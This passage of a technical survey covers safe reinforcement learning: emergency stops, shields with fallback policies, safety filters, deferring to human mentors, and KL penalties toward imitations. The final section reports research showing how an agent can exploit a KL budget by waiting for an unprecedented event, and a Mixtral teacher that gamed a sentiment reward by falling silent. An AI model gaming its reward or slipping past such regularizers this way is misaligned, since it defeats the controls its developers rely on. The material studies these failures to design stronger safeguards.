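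A stop ends the episode. The agent then replaces the reward for the action that led to the stop with a penalty of −c/Γ_min, where Γ_min is the smallest margin in the state where it stopped. Early in training, the margins are wide and many stops are unnecessary, so the penalty is small. The penalty grows as the estimates improve, and the agent recalculates the penalties for past stops.

A second theorem shows when this leads to the best safe policy. Suppose that the best policy always stays at least ζ below the limit and that every margin is at most ζ/2. Then all of that policy's actions pass, because μ + Γ ≤ g + 2Γ ≤ b_h. If c is large enough, the penalty for a single stop exceeds the total reward an episode can give, so the agent gains nothing by triggering one.

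In two simulated navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, MASE kept the total cost within a limit of 20 in every episode, across five random seeds. CPO and two other standard methods repeatedly exceeded the limit, and a method designed for constraints that must hold with certainty exceeded it in some episodes. After convergence, MASE earned less reward than the other methods, probably because overcautious stops limited its exploration.

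Staying within budget is a weak form of safety here, because the agent can take at least 20 unsafe steps in an episode before MASE blocks any action. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and every action passes the test as long as at least 1 of the budget remains. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because it requires a smooth cost function and this cost jumps from 0 to 1.

The more serious objection is that few real systems can stop in every state. MASE uses the emergency stop when no ordinary action passes the safety check, which may be when stopping is hardest. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so at that speed braking cannot prevent it from hitting a wall one metre ahead. The paper motivates its strict constraint with Mars rovers, which have nobody nearby to reset them. It acknowledges the emergency stop as a major limitation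 and suggests that future agents learn a policy for returning to the start. Assuming an emergency stop is more reasonable for a slow robot with a human supervisor nearby.

### Staying where the fallback policy can recover

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, replaces the emergency stop with a check that the agent can perform. A shield is a mechanism that overrides a learned policy's unsafe actions. Bastani's shield assumes known, deterministic dynamics and relies on two definitions:

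- An invariant set is a set of safe states that the fallback policy never leaves once it is inside. For a car whose fallback policy is to brake, the stationary states form such a set.
- A state is recoverable if the fallback policy can reach the invariant set from there within N steps, passing only through safe states.

Before each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's action and then the fallback policy. If the state after the action is recoverable, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts for one step, and the shield checks again.

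Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 100 km/h and the agent chooses an action every tenth of a second. The car's stopping distance is 48.2 metres, so its state is recoverable. Holding its speed for one more step would leave it 47.2 metres from the wall. It would not hit the wall during that step, but it could no longer stop in time. The shield therefore brakes now, and if it keeps braking, the car stops 1.8 metres before the wall.

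Bastani proves by induction that the agent is in a recoverable state at every step. The agent starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. Now suppose that its state at step t is recoverable. There are two cases:

- The learned policy's action passes the check. The dynamics are known and deterministic, so the next state is the one that the shield simulated, which is recoverable.
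- The action fails the check, so the fallback policy acts. Since the current state is recoverable, the fallback policy has a safe path to the invariant set. After one step along this path, the rest of it still leads there. If the agent was already in the invariant set, it remains inside.

In both cases the next state is recoverable. Every recoverable state is safe, so the agent is certain to stay safe at every step, however long it runs.

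The proof makes no assumption about the learned policy. N affects only how often the fallback policy takes over. If a check does not finish in time, treating it as failed preserves safety.

Bastani tested the shield on a cart-pole, a cart that must move while balancing a pole, with a limit of 0.15 radians on the pole's angle. The learned policy was trained on 200-step episodes and was safe for that long without a shield. Over 1,000 steps, its safety fell almost to zero, while the shielded policy remained safe throughout. Another version used a fallback policy that could hold the pole steady near upright but could not recover from elsewhere. It was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because only states in the invariant set were recoverable.

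### How small risks add up over a run

Both cases of the induction depend on accurate predictions. Suppose the car actually brakes at 7 metres per second squared instead of 8. It then needs 55 metres to stop, so if the shield starts braking 50 metres from the wall, the car hits it at about 30 km/h, even though every earlier action passed the check.

With random noise, an action has many possible next states. If the noise has known bounds, the shield can require that the fallback policy be able to recover from all of them. Otherwise, the shield can show only that the fallback policy will probably recover, so the probability of safety that the induction guarantees falls slightly at each step.

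These losses add up over a long run, as in the two-state example. The table shows the probability that a whole run is safe if each step has the given probability of being safe, conditional on all earlier steps being safe. At 99.9% per step, a run of 10,000 steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being safe.

| Safety per step | Whole run of 1,000 steps | Whole run of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
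| 99.99% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.999% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The condition on earlier steps is important because per-step safety rates alone don't determine how many runs are completely safe. If each step is safe in 99.9% of runs, the failures could all occur in the same runs, leaving 99.9% of runs completely safe. They could also be spread evenly, so that every run of 1,000 steps contains one failure. A union bound holds in both cases, but using it to guarantee 99.9% safety for the whole run requires a failure probability per step of at most one in a million for 1,000 steps, and one in ten million for 10,000 steps.

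A guarantee for a fixed number of steps also doesn't cover the step after the last one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) therefore limits the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state before it reaches its goal. This covers the whole task however long it takes, although the method needs a known upper limit on the task's length.

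Checking such small risks by simulation requires many runs. If n simulated recoveries all succeed, we can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below ε only if n is at least about 4.6/ε. For ε = 0.0001, each check requires about 46,000 simulations, and the agent needs a new check at every step.

### A shield that learns the dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces these simulations with a formula. The agent learns a Gaussian-process model of the dynamics from its own data. Before each step, the shield predicts a Gaussian distribution over the state at each of the next N steps, assuming the fallback policy takes over after the first action. It draws an ellipsoid around each prediction. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set,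 the learned policy may act.

The radius of the ellipsoids is z standard deviations, where a standard normal variable is below z with probability 1 − ε_t. For ε_t = 0.0001, z is about 3.7. Stricter checks require almost no extra computation. At ε_t of one in a billion, z rises only to 6.0, while simulation would require 4.6 billion runs per check. But this advantage depends on the predictions remaining Gaussian in the extreme tails, where data are scarcest.

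The tolerance ε_t applies to a single check. The theorem adds the tolerances over the T steps of an episode to get ε, a bound on the probability of failure during the episode. With ε_t = 0.0001, the guaranteed probability of safety is 98% for an episode of 200 steps and 90% for one of 1,000 steps. Most of the bounds that Goodall and Belardinelli report match these figures, although the caption of their results gives ε_t as 0.00001. The risk also adds up across episodes, so after 50 episodes of 200 steps the union bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Tolerances that shrink over time can keep the total finite over an unlimited number of steps.

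As in earlier theorems, a separate δ covers the chance that the learned model is not calibrated.

The theorem makes several further assumptions:

- The user has a fallback policy and an invariant set before learning starts, and the agent begins in that set. In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli derived both from the simulators' equations, so the dynamics were unknown to the agent but not to the designers.
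- The dynamics are smooth, in the sense that a small change in the state or action has a limited effect.
- The distribution of future states is so close to Gaussian that the shield can ignore its skewness and the weight of its tails.

The extended version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* tests the last assumption on 5,000 sampled trajectories per environment. The cart-pole predictions passed for most of the time steps shown. In a task with an obstacle, the predictions failed at 13 of 21 time steps, including the last nine. With so many samples, the tests can detect departures from the assumption that are too small to matter for the average trajectory, but small departures can still make a large difference to the probability of a one-in-10,000 event.

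The proof also has two gaps. First, it shows only that each ellipsoid separately contains the state with probability 1 − ε_t. This does not establish the claim that the whole recovery path is safe with the same probability, because the failure probabilities of the N steps can add up. For a recovery of 20 steps, the union bound on the failure probability is 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 per check. Over an episode of 200 steps, the bound is 0.4, compared with the reported 0.02. The true risk may be much lower, since failures at neighbouring steps tend to coincide.

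Second, the formula for z gives the probability of staying on one side of a single flat boundary, not the probability of staying inside an ellipsoid in several dimensions. At the default setting of z = 3.82, an ellipsoid for four state variables contains 99.4% of a Gaussian distribution, less than the intended 99.99%.

In the experiments, the shield performed better than its corrected bounds suggest. By the end of training, it kept the agent safe in all ten environments, with five runs in each. In seven of them, its return was the highest or tied for highest among the methods that were always safe. But in a cart-pole task that rewards movement, its return was only 30.7. A related shield that was given the exact dynamics reached 65.1 under easier, noise-free conditions. CPO reached 152 but was safe only 98% of the time.

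The agent first collected random experience to build its model. Safety violations occurred early in training, when the model was poorly calibrated and a real robot would most need protection.

The hardest test was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, though the robot still earned the full reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the fallback policy and the size of the invariant set. Finding a large enough set for complicated robots remains unsolved.

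### Long-term safety from yes-or-no feedback

Sometimes the agent has neither a model of the dynamics nor an invariant set, and learns only whether each action was safe. LoBiSaRL, the algorithm that Wachi and colleagues propose for this case, requires that

Pr( every action from now until the end of the episode is safe ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This probability covers the whole run, so an action that is safe now is still unacceptable if it probably leads to a state from which the agent cannot stay safe.

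LoBiSaRL assumes that safety changes slowly, which lets it look ahead without knowing the dynamics. It gives each state-action pair a safety score, which is a weighted sum of m known features. The higher the score, the more likely the pair is to be safe. The agent learns the weights from the yes-or-no labels. It also has a conservative policy, which never moves the state by more than a distance d in one step. For a car, this policy might be to drive slowly at a constant speed.

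If the agent follows the conservative policy, these assumptions imply that the score can fall over k steps by at most

√m × L × (1 + L_c) × k × d.

Here L limits how fast the features change with the state and action, and L_c limits how fast the conservative policy's action changes with the state. √m is the largest possible length of the weight vector. The agent can therefore act safely if the pessimistic estimate of its current score is high enough to allow for the largest possible fall before the end of the episode. Departing from the conservative policy can move the state further, which makes a larger fall possible. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest reward that still meets this safety condition.

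The approach avoids Bastani's requirement for exact dynamics, but it may be very restrictive. The limit d has to hold in every state, including those where the agent is moving fast. If each time step is a tenth of a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres per step whatever the driver does, so d must be at least 2.8 metres if the state space includes that speed. Over 100 steps, the agent would have to allow for a change of 280 metres. If the car never exceeds 10 km/h, it would have to allow for 28 metres. The method therefore suits slow systems better than the speeding car that motivates it.

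In their experiments, Wachi and colleagues found LoBiSaRL safer than existing methods without a significant loss of reward.

### When safety does not reduce final performance

The hopping robot shows that a shield can prevent the learned policy from doing anything useful. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that this loss can be avoided if the safety filter (their term for a mechanism like Bastani's shield) is permissive enough.

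Under a categorical safety requirement, the probability of ever entering a failure state must be zero. Let Ω be the largest set of safe states within which some policy can keep the agent forever. In a state in Ω, an action is safe if every possible next state is also in Ω. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

Suppose that the agent starts in Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The theorem has three parts:

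1. The agent never enters a failure state, whatever the learning algorithm proposes during training.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges when the filter is part of the environment, provided that its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
3. If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then running it with the same filter gives a return within ε of the best policy that never fails. This holds from every state in Ω.

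The third part holds because the agent effectively chooses from the same safe actions in the original and filtered problems. In the filtered problem, it may propose any action, but the filter can output every safe action and no others. The best achievable value is therefore the same in every state.

The filter also blocks no action that an acceptable policy could take. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that once an agent leaves Ω, no fixed policy can avoid failure with certainty. Any policy that could leave Ω therefore violates the categorical requirement. In SAILR's terms, the optimal policy never triggers an intervention.

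The result compares performance with that of the best policy that never fails, which may earn much less reward than the best unrestricted policy. It also applies only to performance at the end of training and doesn't show how quickly the agent learns. Unlike SAILR, the method does not prepare the agent to act without the filter. The filter corrects unsafe proposed actions without any penalty, so the learned policy may keep proposing them and needs the filter permanently.

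The requirement for a perfect filter is hard to meet. If the car's filter assumes braking at only 4 metres per second squared, it remains safe but starts braking about 96 metres from the wall instead of 48. If the task rewards fast driving close to the wall, training cannot recover the reward lost by braking early. A shield with a weak fallback policy or a small invariant set has the same problem.

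The categorical requirement also excludes many realistic environments. In the two-state example, the risky action leads to B with probability 0.005, so a perfect filter always blocks it, and would do so even if the probability were one in a trillion. With Gaussian noise in every state variable, any state is a possible next state, so no action can rule out failure, Ω is empty, and the theorem provides no guarantee. The theorem requires bounded disturbances, and it does not cover a shield that is only probably correct, such as the one by Goodall and Belardinelli.

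Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with five random seeds. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could stop safely. This filter, which is essentially Bastani's check, prevented every violation. The second filter used a neural network to assess safety without simulating a recovery. It allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or ordinary reinforcement learning.

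Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation-based filter also learned faster and collected more reward than the others, probably because it lost less time to crashes. However, training the fallback policy took 2 million simulator steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for the tasks. The violation counts include only violations during task training.

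## Deferring to a human mentor

Most of the methods so far let the agent start again, in a new episode or after an emergency stop, but an agent in the real world may have only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which, so it can only guess, however carefully it estimates values.

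The fallback policy here is a mentor, usually a person, who knows the environment and can choose the agent's action at any step. A mentor's attention is limited, so the agent should learn to ask for help less often.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assumes very little about its environment. The environment need not be an MDP, since what happens next may depend on the entire history. The agent has a countable list of world models, each a complete set of rules for how the environment responds. It gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict the observations well gain weight.

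At each step, the agent selects models in order of weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then scores every policy by its lowest expected return across the selected models and picks the policy with the highest score. The table gives an invented example, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| World model | Weight | Return of the usual route | Return of a new shortcut |
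|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent selects the first three models and prefers the shortcut, whose worst return among them is 0.7. With β = 0.97, it also selects model 4, in which the shortcut is disastrous, so it keeps to the usual route.

The agent uses a partly random test to decide whether to defer. It draws one world model at random according to the weights, and one model of the mentor from a second list that it updates whenever the mentor acts. Let X be the return that this mentor would get in this world, Y the score of the agent's own best policy, and Z a random positive number, for example between 0 and 2. The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

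In the example with β = 0.97, Y is 0.5. If the agent draws world model 1 and a mentor who would take the shortcut, X is 0.9, so the agent defers with probability 0.2. If the mentor then takes the shortcut and all goes well, model 4 loses its weight and the agent can use the shortcut itself.

### Leaving the first time to the mentor

The safety theorem of Cohen and Hutter concerns events that have never happened before. The order of its quantifiers is important:

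1. The designer chooses a limit on computing time and memory, and gives the agent every world model within that limit. The true environment must be one of these models.
2. Take any event E that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action, cheaply enough that adding this check to a world model keeps the model within the limit.
3. For this event and any δ > 0, there is a β below 1 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time step: if E has never happened, it does not happen now unless the mentor chooses the action.

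The designer doesn't have to describe E or even know about it. But β can depend on E, so the theorem does not provide a single β that works equally well for every event.

The proof uses a doomsday model, which matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights fixed until then. Bad luck can reduce the true model's weight, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k. As long as the true model's weight does not fall too far, the doomsday model's weight stays above 1 − β. The models that the agent leaves out weigh less than 1 − β in total, so the doomsday model must be among those it selects. The agent therefore gives a score of zero to any policy that would cause E immediately. It prefers any policy with a positive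 score, and defers to the mentor if there is none.

The resulting failure probability is at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the doomsday model).

If the true model has a prior weight of 0.001 and the doomsday model has a thousandth of that weight, β must be at least 0.99999995 for δ = 0.05. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the resulting weights as the new prior. If this raises the true model's weight to 0.9 and the doomsday model still has a thousandth of that weight, β can fall to 0.999955.

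The proof also shows that one β covers many events at once without a union bound, because the guarantee can fail for any of them only if the true model's weight falls too far. It covers every event whose doomsday model starts above a certain fraction of the true model's weight. Only finitely many doomsday models can start above that fraction, because the weights sum to 1, so one β can't cover an infinite class of events.

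Unlike the shields that are safe with probability 99.99% per step, this guarantee does not weaken over time. One reason is that it restricts the agent's choices more than their outcomes. In the two-state example, if E is "the agent takes the risky action", a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the first attempt to the mentor. But if E is "the agent is in B", the theorem does not rule out the risky action. Once the agent is in B, any action completes the event, so every policy has a score of zero and the agent defers. The event then counts as the mentor's, even though the mentor took over only after the agent had reached B. To rule out the risky action, E has to describe the choice, for instance as "the agent takes an action with more than a 0.1% chance of leading to B".

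The protection also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor takes the risky action once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent taking it at every step. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent also leaves it to the mentor to try harmless new things first.

### Matching the mentor in the long run

Two further theorems about performance also assume that the mentor's true policy is on the agent's list. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's value or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

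These results set no time limit, so they don't show how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor or how often it asks for help along the way. They also compare the agent with the mentor from the situation the agent has reached, so an agent in state B satisfies the comparison because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues raise this as their main objection to such guarantees. Safety therefore has to come from the theorem about unprecedented events.

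The agent cannot compute its posterior weights exactly, because Bayes' rule divides each weight by a sum over infinitely many models. If every model is a program that is certain to finish, the agent can evaluate the models one at a time and approximate the sum, since the prior weights of the remaining models limit how much they could add. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that does this. But the truth-in-class assumption is almost harmless only if the class is much broader and includes models whose probabilities a program can approach only from below. With such a class, the agent can never determine how close its approximation is.

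Even the approximate algorithm is far too slow for most purposes, because it examines every possible future up to a horizon. With γ = 0.99, an accuracy of 0.01 requires a horizon of 459 steps. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ possible futures over that horizon. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves similar results for another idealized agent, which hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization risky. The agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than time. Its optimizing policy does not trigger any given low-complexity event until a mentor does. Computable approximations also remain future work.

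### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference altogether. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers that describes the situation, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, so the agent's regret is

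(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs),

with both products taken over the inputs that the agent sees.

The goal is for the expected regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the expected regret equals the agent's total probability of a catastrophe. A bound on regret therefore also bounds that probability, with no separate δ for estimation error. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

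Plaut and colleagues first prove that this goal is impossible in general. Any algorithm that queries the mentor in a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, an interval split into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about which action is safe in the others.

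Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks the mentor 100 times. In at least 99% of the sections it has to guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. Under the paper's formula with L = 1 (L limits how fast risk changes with the input), a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 495,000 such mistakes, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

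### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues allow two versions of this condition. The first requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. The second requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. It also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated in any small region. Neither version holds in the impossibility proof, because its mentors can choose independently in an ever-growing number of sections.

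The algorithm has two parts. The first predicts the mentor's action and improves by asking the mentor at random steps. The second searches the earlier inputs for which the agent asked the mentor because the situation was unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor chose the predicted action, it finds the one most similar to the current input. If even that one is too different, the agent asks the mentor instead of acting.

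The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the risk each one adds. With a single input feature and a million steps, the theorem's main terms give about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1%. The agent asks the mentor for help in about 10% of steps. These figures are for L = 1 and leave out constants and logarithms.

The agent sets its distance threshold at the start of a run, based on the planned length T. A longer planned run makes the threshold stricter, which lowers the total risk. The total risk does not fall as time passes within a run.

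### Advice for similar situations

The limit on the cost of a mistake comes from an assumption called local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′, with the mentor's actions m(x) and m(x′),

| μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If situations x and x′ are similar, following the advice for x′ in x is nearly as safe as following the right advice for x. For example, Plaut and colleagues note that 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

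Often, though, a small change in state can make a safe action catastrophic. The car heading for a wall in the earlier example needs 48.2 metres to stop and covers 2.8 metres in each step. If a catastrophe occurs when braking can no longer prevent the crash, the car can safely hold its speed for another step at 51.1 metres from the wall but not at 50.9. If the mentor brakes at the last possible moment, the mentor's advice at 51.1 metres would be catastrophic at 50.9, and no finite L satisfies the assumption.

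But if the mentor always starts to brake at 55 metres, the advice to hold speed comes only from positions beyond 55 metres. Holding speed becomes dangerous only below 51 metres, at least 4 metres from any of those positions, so the assumption holds with L = 0.25 per metre. This kind of agent therefore needs a mentor who keeps a safety margin as well as never crashing.

The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach and train an agent to recognize irreversible states, such as an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table. The agent tries to avoid these states and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control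 tasks, this method needed less data and fewer interventions than existing ones. But the helper repairs the damage afterwards, which does not work for a true catastrophe.

### Earning reward without resets

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can also earn high reward when its actions permanently change which states it can reach. The follow-up shows that it can, under similar assumptions. It defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same starting state. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven therefore has regret nearly as large as the total available reward.

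Plaut and colleagues reach this result in three steps. First, they convert a learner that always sees the mentor's answer into one that sees a random sample of answers. They then add the rule of asking the mentor in unfamiliar states, which makes the learner avoid catastrophes. Finally, they show that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last step works because the agent never uses the payoffs, so the bound on catastrophes holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function measures how much the agent's action shifts the probabilities of the next state away from those under the mentor's action. If these shifts add up to ρ over the run, the agent's state probabilities at any step differ from the mentor's by at most ρ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this difference in states lowers the agent's expected reward by at most ρ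 per step, or ρT over T steps. Since ρ shrinks as T grows, the loss per step goes to zero.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question are both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of state features. The table shows how long a run would have to be for both to become small.

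| State features | Steps until the agent asks 10% of the time | Steps until it asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 5 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

At ten steps per second, 10²² steps would take about 30 trillion years. The agent starts with no data and has to ask questions across the whole state space, and the number of regions to cover grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of initial records could help considerably, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

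The agent also cannot improve on its mentor, because it learns from the mentor's answers rather than from rewards. According to the follow-up, an earlier algorithm by Kosoy can reach optimal reward with a suboptimal mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That algorithm requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

### A learned imitation as the fallback

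A developer could try to avoid the questions by training a model to imitate the mentor and keeping the agent close to the imitation. Developers do something similar when they fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence between the new policy and a base model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitation gives much weaker protection than staying close to the mentor's actual policy.

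KL divergence is a strict measure when the base policy is the mentor's own policy. If the base policy gives an action probability p, an agent that always takes that action has a divergence of ln(1/p), which is infinite if p is zero. (A 1% limit on total variation distance, another common measure, would let the agent take a forbidden action 1% of the time.) But an imitation of the mentor can rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. If the mentor never takes a risky action and the imitation gives it a probability of 1%, the imitation is very accurate, yet an agent that always takes the risky action has a KL divergence of only 4.6 from the imitation.

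The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues extends this argument to whole strategies. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the mentor and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the mentor will behave as usual until some new event and then start maximizing the agent's reward. Past behaviour cannot refute it, because the event has not happened yet. If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, this hypothesis has about a billionth of the weight of the hypothesis that the mentor never switches. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue near-maximal reward for any length of time, with a one-time penalty of 30 bits (about 21 in the units above).

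More data about the mentor helps little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. This matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous. The paper assumes it is, because designers rarely specify exactly what they want.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. With a total KL budget of 20 per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence from silence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. Even with a budget of 10, the agent used almost all of it to move towards silence. Another language model preferred the base model's teaching to the trained agent's in 89% of comparisons at a budget of 20 and 85%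 at a budget of 10.

With a budget of 10, an agent can be certain to do something that the base model does in only about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. The experiment supports the claim that an agent needs only a small budget to push an imitation into simple, unhuman behaviour. It does not test whether reward-maximizing strategies are simple in general, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

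The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to it. Suppose that three plausible models give the risky action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and staying put probabilities of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. The imitator then never takes the risky action, stays put with probability 0.98, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.02.

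If the imitator's plausibility threshold is low enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the plausible models include the true mentor at every step. In that case, the pessimistic imitation never assigns an action a higher probability than the mentor does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitation is therefore within the same budget of the mentor, and cannot take an action that the mentor would never take.

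This again requires a mentor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking the mentor have a finite sum over unlimited time. That still allows the probability to fall only slightly faster than 1/∛t, which would mean on the order of 10,000 questions in the first million steps. The imitator is also intractable, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They mention that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the mentor's behaviour.
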